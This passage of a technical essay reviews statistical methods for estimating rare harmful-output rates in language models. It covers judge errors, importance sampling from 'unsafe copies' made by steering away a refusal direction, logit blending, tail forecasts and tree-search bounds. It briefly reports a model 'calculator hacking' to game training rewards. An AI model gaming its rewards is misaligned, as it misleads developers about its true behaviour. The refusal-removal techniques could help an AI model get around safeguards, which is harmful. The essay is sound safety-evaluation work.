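Reports can also confuse the rate per prompt with the rate per answer. Kaur's example is Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2. Anthropic tested the model on 328 held-out prompts, and on four of them (1.2%, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.3% to 3.1%) it gave a response more harmful than a standard refusal. But Anthropic sampled five answers per prompt, or 1,640 in all, and did not report how many were harmful. If each of the four prompts produced between one and five harmful answers, the rate per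 answer was between 0.24% and 1.2%. Users would want to know the rate per answer, because they receive single answers.

In a preliminary review of nine reports from leading developers, Kaur found only one result that gave the exact numbers of both failures and cases. None of the reports gave the information about related cases that a reader would need to interpret such a result.

### Errors by the judge

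A judge that makes mistakes can hide a low failure rate completely. Let r be the share of real failures that the judge catches, f the share of acceptable answers that it wrongly flags, and θ the true failure rate. The measured rate is then

rθ + f(1 − θ).

*Measuring the Prevalence of Policy-Violating Content with ML-Assisted Sampling and LLM Labeling* (Dobi, Manickavasagam and colleagues, 2026) describes how this affects Pinterest, which uses a language model to estimate how often its users see forbidden content. If the true rate is 0.1% and the model wrongly flags 0.1% of acceptable items, about half of the flagged items are false alarms. When failures are rare, false alarms distort the estimate much more than missed failures do.

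Suppose a developer wants to certify a failure rate below 0.1% with a judge that catches 90% of failures and wrongly flags 0.5% of acceptable answers. The judge would flag 0.5% of answers from a model version that never fails and 0.59% from a version exactly at the limit. Telling these apart with 80% power takes about 43,000 prompts, whereas with a perfect judge 2,995 prompts without a failure would be enough.

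Even that assumes the developer knows the judge's error rates exactly. In principle, anyone who knows them can recover the true rate with a correction that Rogan and Gladen published in 1978:

θ = (measured rate − f)/(r − f).

The developer has to estimate r and f by comparing the judge's verdicts with people's on a sample of answers. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) gives a confidence interval for the corrected rate. In *Noisy but Valid*, Feng, Shen and colleagues (2026) developed a test for certifying that a failure rate is below a limit. They convert the limit on the true rate into a limit on the measured rate, f + (r − f) × limit, then lower it to allow for chance in both the test and the estimates of the judge's errors.

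By Feng and colleagues' formula, the developer in the example would need people to label about 17,000 acceptable answers before a perfect version could pass half the time, even if the judge scored unlimited answers. If people instead read 2,995 of the version's own answers and found them all acceptable, they could certify directly that the version meets the limit. The judge saves labour mainly when the limit is higher, such as the 25% Feng and colleagues use to illustrate their method.

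An easier option for rare failures is to have a person check every answer the judge flags. With 3,000 prompts and the same judge, that person would usually read about 15 answers. Checking removes the false alarms but not the missed failures, so the developer has to divide the 3 in the rule of three by r.

The table shows how much this matters for four judges that *How Reliable Is Your Jailbreak Judge?* (2026) compared with human labels on 596 answers. The false alarm rates follow from the precision and accuracy the paper reports.

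| Judge | Failures caught | Acceptable answers wrongly flagged | Prompts without a confirmed failure needed to rule out 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 97% | 16% | 3,100 |
| Phi-3.5-mini | 65% | 13% | 4,600 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 17% | 0.9% | 17,200 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 6% | 0.6% | 50,800 |

The judges with the fewest false alarms missed most of the real failures. Almost half of the 596 answers were harmful, and a judge may raise fewer false alarms on ordinary conversations. But a developer who chose a judge only for its low false alarm rate could easily end up with one that flags almost nothing.

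If a check never detects a failure, a result of zero is meaningless, and no statistical correction can recover the failure rate. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, examined the automated quality check on their company's food-ordering agent. It passed all 100 conversations in one batch, in which human reviewers confirmed 23 distinct defects. The judge model had often described such problems in its notes, but the final check ignored its notes and scores and failed a conversation only if the agent crashed, did not reply or broke a fixed rule. A developer can guard against this by planting known failures and confirming that the whole system reports them.

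Judge errors also make it harder to compare versions, because the measured difference is only (r − f) times the true one and the false alarms add noise. With the judge in the example, detecting a fall in the failure rate from 1% to 0.5% takes about 7,100 prompts per version instead of 3,679. This assumes the judge's error rates are the same for both versions. If training changes the style of the answers, the false alarm rate could change by more than the failure rate does.

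### From test prompts to real use

A limit from the rule of three applies only to the population the prompts came from. Kaur compared the wording of AdvBench and HarmBench prompts with 9,089 real user requests. The benchmark prompts were more than three times as similar to one another as to the real requests. This is unsurprising because the benchmarks consist of harmful requests, and their prompts may resemble real attacks more closely. Kaur knew of no large public collection of real attacks that could be used to check this.

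Developers with access to real conversations can test on those instead. Williams and colleagues had unreleased OpenAI models continue real ChatGPT conversations and predicted whether each kind of misbehaviour would become more or less common. They were right 84% of the time among rates that changed by a factor of at least 1.5. They were right 92% of the time for the kinds of disallowed content that allowed a comparison with predictions based on prompts that had caused trouble before, which were right 54% of the time.

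Even so, some forecasts were far off. "Calculator hacking", a way for a model to game its training rewards, first appeared in GPT-5.1. The team predicted that GPT-5.4 would do it in 1.7 of every 100,000 conversations, but the actual figure was 35.2. Williams and colleagues attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated environment and the real product, and a larger sample would not have corrected errors of that kind.

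Even a low failure rate can mean many failures in a widely used product. The table shows how many failures a day are still possible after a test with no failures, assuming a million uses a day, test prompts that match real use, and a judge that makes no mistakes.

| Clean test prompts | 95% upper limit on the failure rate | Expected failures a day at that limit |
|---|---|---|
| 299 | 1% | 10,000 |
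| 2,995 | 0.1% | 1,000 |
| 29,956 | 0.01% | 100 |
| About 3 million | 0.0001% | 1 |

*Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs* (2026) notes that 2,000 sampled answers per model typically contain no failures, which does not establish that the failure rate is zero. By the rule of three, that result is consistent with up to 1,500 failures a day in a model used a million times a day. If the model also had no failures in 2,000 answers before fine-tuning, the developer cannot tell whether the training made them rarer. To find out without millions of prompts, the developer has to make failures more common in the test or extrapolate from conditions in which they are common enough to count.

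## Estimating failure rates too low to count

Suppose two models each fail once in a million uses. One has the same tiny chance of failing on every prompt, while the other always fails on one prompt in a million and never on the rest. Counting failures directly would take millions of answers for either model. For the first, a developer can reduce that number by sampling from a related model that gives bad answers more often. For the second, the developer has to find the bad prompts or predict how bad they will be.

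### Importance sampling

Importance sampling estimates how often a model fails on a given prompt by using answers from an unsafe copy that fails often. Each failure gets a weight, which corrects for how much more likely the copy was to produce it. With k answers from the copy, the estimate is

(1/k) × Σ [p(x)/q(x)] × h(x),

where p(x) is the probability that the tested model gives answer x, q(x) is the probability that the unsafe copy gives it, and h(x) is 1 if the judge counts the answer as a failure and 0 otherwise.

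Suppose the tested model gives a harmful answer to some request once in 10,000 tries, and the unsafe copy does so 40% of the time. If the copy makes every harmful answer more common by the same factor, each harmful answer has a weight of 0.0001/0.4, or 0.00025. About 200 of 500 answers from the copy will be harmful, which gives an estimate of 200 × 0.00025/500 = 0.0001, matching the true rate. The standard error is about 5.5% of that rate. Direct sampling would need 3.3 million answers to be as precise.

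The method can go badly wrong if the copy favours some kinds of failure over others. Suppose the harmful answers come in two kinds:

| Kind of harmful answer | Tested model | Unsafe copy | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain instructions | 2 in 100,000 | 40% | 0.00005 |
| Instructions inside a story | 8 in 100,000 | 0.1% | 0.08 |

The true rate is still 10 in 100,000. But there is a 61% chance that 500 answers from the copy include no harmful stories, and the estimate is then about 2 in 100,000. One harmful story raises it to 18, and two raise it to 34. The estimate is correct on average over many runs, but no single run gives a value close to the true rate. When no harmful story appears, the weights are all equal and the usual 95% interval runs from about 1.8 to 2.2 in 100,000, so the developer would see a precise estimate that is only a fifth of the true rate.

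*Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) calls this problem under-coverage and warns that the resulting weights can become extremely large. Longer answers make this worse because an answer's weight is the product of the ratios for all its tokens. With a ratio of 1.05 per token, a 200-token answer has a weight of about 17,000.

One way to limit the weights is to draw some of the samples from the original distribution. *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability* (2026) does this when it applies importance sampling to test inputs instead of answers. If a tenth of the samples come from the original distribution, no weight can exceed 10. This limit is still loose for very rare failures, since one failure with a weight of 10 among 500 samples would add two percentage points to an estimate that should be 0.01%.

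### A test on five language models

In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) first measured how often apparently safe models fail when asked repeatedly. They gave five open models 313 harmful requests without a jailbreak. The table compares a single answer at temperature 0 with 10,000 answers at temperature 1.

| Model | Requests with a harmful single answer | Requests with at least one harmful answer in 10,000 |
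|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Judge errors may account for part of the last column. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would find at least one "harmful" answer for 63% of requests, even if the model never failed.

Angell and colleagues built the unsafe copies without any training. They compared each model's internal activity on harmful and harmless requests, used the difference to find a direction associated with refusal, and partly removed that direction while the model was running. To limit the weights, they could mix the copy's prediction for each token with the original model's. They could also switch to the original model after the first few tokens, since tokens from the original do not change the weight. With an equal mix and a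 switch after ten tokens, for example, no weight could exceed 2¹⁰, or 1,024.

They chose the steering strength, the mix and the switching point using a tenth of the requests. They generated answers with random settings, then picked the settings that made the harmful answers most probable, giving more weight to answers the original model was more likely to produce. They then used these settings for every request.

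The estimates generally matched those from 10,000 direct samples but required 10 to 20 times fewer answers. The method also worked for sycophancy and made-up facts, with 20 prompts for each, and it reduced the number of answers needed most where failures were rarest.

This evidence is strongest for failure rates that 10,000 samples can measure. A prompt with a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 has a 37% chance of showing no failures in the direct sample, and Angell and colleagues left prompts with no observed failures out of the comparison. At that rate, the direct estimates for the remaining prompts would be 58% too high on average. Some importance sampling estimates were far lower, including one of 5 in a trillion, which direct sampling cannot confirm.

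The judge's false alarms also distort the estimate more than they would in direct sampling. In the numerical example, the unsafe copy refuses about 60% of the time and the tested model almost always refuses, so a refusal has an average weight of about 1.7. If the judge wrongly flags one refusal among 500 answers, the estimate rises by 0.33 percentage points, or 33 times the true rate.

An accurate estimate for one prompt may not hold for similar prompts. Angell and colleagues had another model reword 309 of the requests 25 times each, without trying to make them more effective. The estimated failure rate often changed by several orders of magnitude. For one request about spreading xenophobia, Phi-4's estimated rate rose from about one in a million to 19%. Picking the worst of 25 estimates tends to overstate the failure rate (the winner's curse), but fresh direct samples confirmed that the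 rewordings mattered. With 100 answers per prompt, Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful answer to 11% of the original requests and 61% of the worst rewordings.

### Extrapolating from a less safe model

Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, also use an unsafe copy, but they don't use weights. They blend the two models' logits, the raw scores that determine the probability of each next token, in varying proportions. They measure how often the blend complies with a harmful request at proportions where compliance is common, then extrapolate the trend to the original model.

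They found that the logarithm of the compliance rate falls roughly in a straight line as the original model's share of the blend grows. If the blend complies 40% of the time at a 60% share and 4% at a 70% share, extending the line gives 0.4% at 80% and 0.004% for the original model alone.

Pernice and Aranguri took requests that Qwen 3 4B had refused 100 times in a row and tested whether their method could tell which ones it would comply with at least once in 100,000 tries. The method matched direct sampling while using up to 30 times fewer answers. It also did better than importance sampling, but their version of importance sampling used the unsafe copy without the mixing, switching and tuning that Angell and colleagues added. The test measured only how well each method ranked the requests, so a method whose estimates were all ten times too high would have scored just as well. The straight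 line is an empirical pattern, and Pernice and Aranguri say it may not hold elsewhere.

In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) sample only from the original model, without using an unsafe copy. They regularly shift effort to partly written answers that seem likely to end in a failure, based on the model's internal activity.

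### Forecasting the worst prompts

The methods so far start from a given prompt. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, ask how dangerous the worst prompt will be among many that nobody has tested yet. They measure each test prompt's probability p of producing a failure and convert it to a score,

ψ = −log(−log p).

The method assumes that, among the highest scores, the logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score falls linearly as the score rises. Extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, predicts this for many distributions but not all. The method fits a line to the ten highest scores and extends it.

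Suppose, for example, that the most dangerous 1% of prompts each fail at least 0.01% of the time, and the most dangerous 0.1% fail at least 0.1% of the time. Each tenfold step then multiplies −log p by three quarters. The forecast failure rate is 0.56% for the worst prompt in 10,000 and 5.4% for the worst in a million.

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 prompts for each of 19 questions about dangerous chemicals and pathogens. They used 100 to 1,000 of these to forecast the worst among 10,000 to 90,000 others. The forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value 72% of the time, but the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 50. The other 28% must have been off by at least 3.5 orders of magnitude on average. A simpler method, which fitted a bell curve to all the scores, had an average error of 2.4 orders of magnitude and underestimated the risk 72% of the time,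 compared with 34% for the straight-line forecasts.

Most of these tests measured the probability of one particular sentence or keyword as a stand-in for harm, because computing it takes a single pass through the model. In a smaller experiment, Jones and colleagues sampled at least 100 full answers per prompt and checked whether a keyword appeared. Those forecasts were off by a factor of only about 1.5, but the probabilities were higher, which left less room for error.

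In all these experiments, the test prompts and the later prompts came from the same source. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably* (Schwarzer and Niekum, 2026) shows that the forecast can fail even then, if the small test set misses a rare and dangerous kind of prompt. If one prompt in 100,000 is of that kind, a test set of 1,000 has a 1% chance of containing one, while a million uses would include about ten. When the test set contains none, the line describes only the ordinary prompts.

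On real user prompts marked as toxic, they forecast the highest probability that a model would begin its reply with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all eleven models they tried, in one example by 1.8 orders of magnitude.

Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model until the forecast becomes accurate. In a game where a model must keep a password secret, this cut the squared forecast error on new prompts by a factor of about 60. It also lowered the worst-case risk about as much as training directly against that risk. But this method turns the forecast into a training target, so a developer would need to check the result on kinds of prompts not used in training.

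### Bounds that hold with certainty

*Sound Probabilistic Safety Bounds for Large Language Models* (Nazeri, Schmuck et al., 2026) gives a method for calculating a minimum failure rate for one prompt without sampling error. The possible answers form a tree that branches at each token. A program explores the branches that seem most likely to lead to harm and adds up the exact probabilities of the harmful answers it finds. If it finds two, with probabilities of three in a million and one in a million, the failure rate is at least four in a million, whatever the unexplored branches contain.

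The guarantee applies only to harm as the judge defines it, and it requires that an answer with a harmful beginning stay harmful however it continues. In three of the four experiments, the judge was a list of forbidden words. Such a list meets this requirement automatically, but a refusal that mentioned one of the words would also count as harmful.

The upper bound on the failure rate comes from ordinary sampling, so it holds only at a stated confidence level. In one experiment with Llama 3.2 3B, the lower bound was about 1 in 2.4 million and the upper bound was 5.2%, more than 100,000 times higher. The lower bound proved that the model could fail, while direct sampling of the same number of tokens found no failures. However, a developer who wants to claim that failures are rarer than some limit needs the upper bound, which the tree search does not improve. In principle, the program could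 calculate an upper bound by subtracting the probabilities of all the harmless answers it finds from 100%, but a model can word a refusal in far too many ways for this to get close to one in a million.

### Scoring the estimators

Researchers who compare these methods have to decide how heavily to penalize each kind of error. Common scoring rules based on logarithms or ratios give an estimate of zero an infinite penalty.

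Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, designed a rule that avoids this. For a true probability q and an estimate p, the penalty is

∫ (t − q)(t + ε)^(−α) dt, from q to p.

The small constant ε keeps the penalty finite when p is zero, and α sets the balance between the two kinds of error. At α = 1.5, the penalties for being ten times too high and ten times too low are about equal. At α = 2, the penalty for being ten times too low is 4.8 times the penalty for being ten times too high, if ε is negligible. The penalty is smallest when the estimate equals the truth, so the rule never rewards deliberate exaggeration.

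Parulekar and Liu used a test problem described in *Low Probability Estimation in Language Models*, a post by the Alignment Research Center. The task is to estimate how often random input makes a small model choose one particular token, with true probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Their estimator breaks the rare event into a series of more common steps and multiplies the steps' probabilities. With equal penalties for overestimates and underestimates, it beat the best earlier method on two models and tied on a third. With heavier penalties for underestimates, the earlier method did better because it tended to overestimate.

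The scoring rule can compare estimators only where the true probabilities are known. Even 4.3 billion samples gave a reference value with a standard error of 48% for the rarest events. The models had one to four layers, and Parulekar and Liu say that their estimates are not safety certificates.

### What each method needs

| Method | Question it answers | What it needs | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
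| Importance sampling (Angell and colleagues) | How often does this prompt cause a failure? | Model weights and a judge | Correct on average, but any one run may be far off |
| Blended models (Pernice and Aranguri) | The same | A less safe copy, both models' logits and a judge | None if the trend bends |
| Tail forecast (Jones and colleagues) | How bad is the worst of n prompts? | Representative prompts and a failure probability for each | None if the tail bends or the sample misses a kind of prompt |
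| Tree search (Nazeri and colleagues) | How often, at least, does this prompt cause a failure? | Model weights and a judge that can score partial answers | A certain minimum, according to the judge |

A developer could combine importance sampling with the tail forecast by using it to estimate the failure probabilities for the forecast, in place of the probability of a single sentence or keyword. Angell and colleagues tried something similar, using 30% of their reworded requests to predict the worst case among the other 70%. The predictions were accurate, but they split the rewordings at random, so almost every original request had rewordings in both groups. The result therefore does not show that the method can predict the risk from new requests.

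### After fine-tuning has targeted the failures

Fine-tuning can remove the failures that are easy to detect and leave the others. In the numerical example, if training eliminates the plain harmful instructions but not the stories, the true rate falls only from 10 to 8 in 100,000. If the unsafe copy still mostly gives plain instructions, which now have weights near zero, there is again a 61% chance that 500 answers include no stories. If they include none, the estimate will be almost zero, and the developer would conclude that training had solved the problem.

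A developer can reduce this risk by making unsafe copies by several methods, such as steering, prompting and fine-tuning, and investigating any large differences between their results. Blending models has a similar weakness. A copy with its refusals removed may not reveal failures unrelated to refusal, and a new round of training could make the trend nonlinear.

For the tail forecast, the developer has to draw new prompts after each round. If the training data included the ten most dangerous prompts, their scores would fall and lower the forecast, even if similar prompts were as dangerous as before. Schwarzer and Niekum also point out that training which lowers every risk score by the same factor leaves the shape of the tail unchanged, so a forecast that was too low before may still be too low.

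The minimum failure rate found by a tree search is valid for any version of the model, but a lower minimum after training is not evidence of improvement. Failures may have become rarer, or the search program may have become worse at finding them.

### New forking paths

Each method also adds settings that a developer could adjust after seeing the result. Angell and colleagues had to choose a judge threshold and the settings for the unsafe copy. Jones and colleagues fitted their line to ten scores, while Schwarzer and Niekum used fifty for the toxic prompts. The comparison between estimators also depends on the choice of α.

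Choosing among several estimates can be especially misleading when most of them are too low. In the numerical example, a developer who ran importance sampling five times and kept the lowest estimate would miss the harmful stories completely 99% of the time. Averaging all five runs would remove this bias.

Zhou (2026), in *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, shows that a false result about rare outputs can look convincing. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts, adding noise to a model's input seemed to make the tail of its toxicity scores much heavier, with extreme scores more common relative to moderately high ones. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was 30 times smaller. The pilot data had passed a standard test of whether the assumed curve fitted them. The judge's scores also could not exceed 1, which distorted the results. When Zhou converted the scores to a scale without limits,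 the tails that had seemed heavy became light.

Before the larger runs, Zhou set checks that required a minimum number of extreme scores, an acceptable fit, and an estimate that hardly moved when the cut-off for "extreme" changed. A safety developer could register similar checks, along with all the estimator's settings, before testing the final version. The developer could also run the method with those same settings on an earlier version whose failures are common enough to count directly. A clear disagreement between the estimate and the count would be a good reason not to use the method, though agreement would not prove that it works at one in a million.
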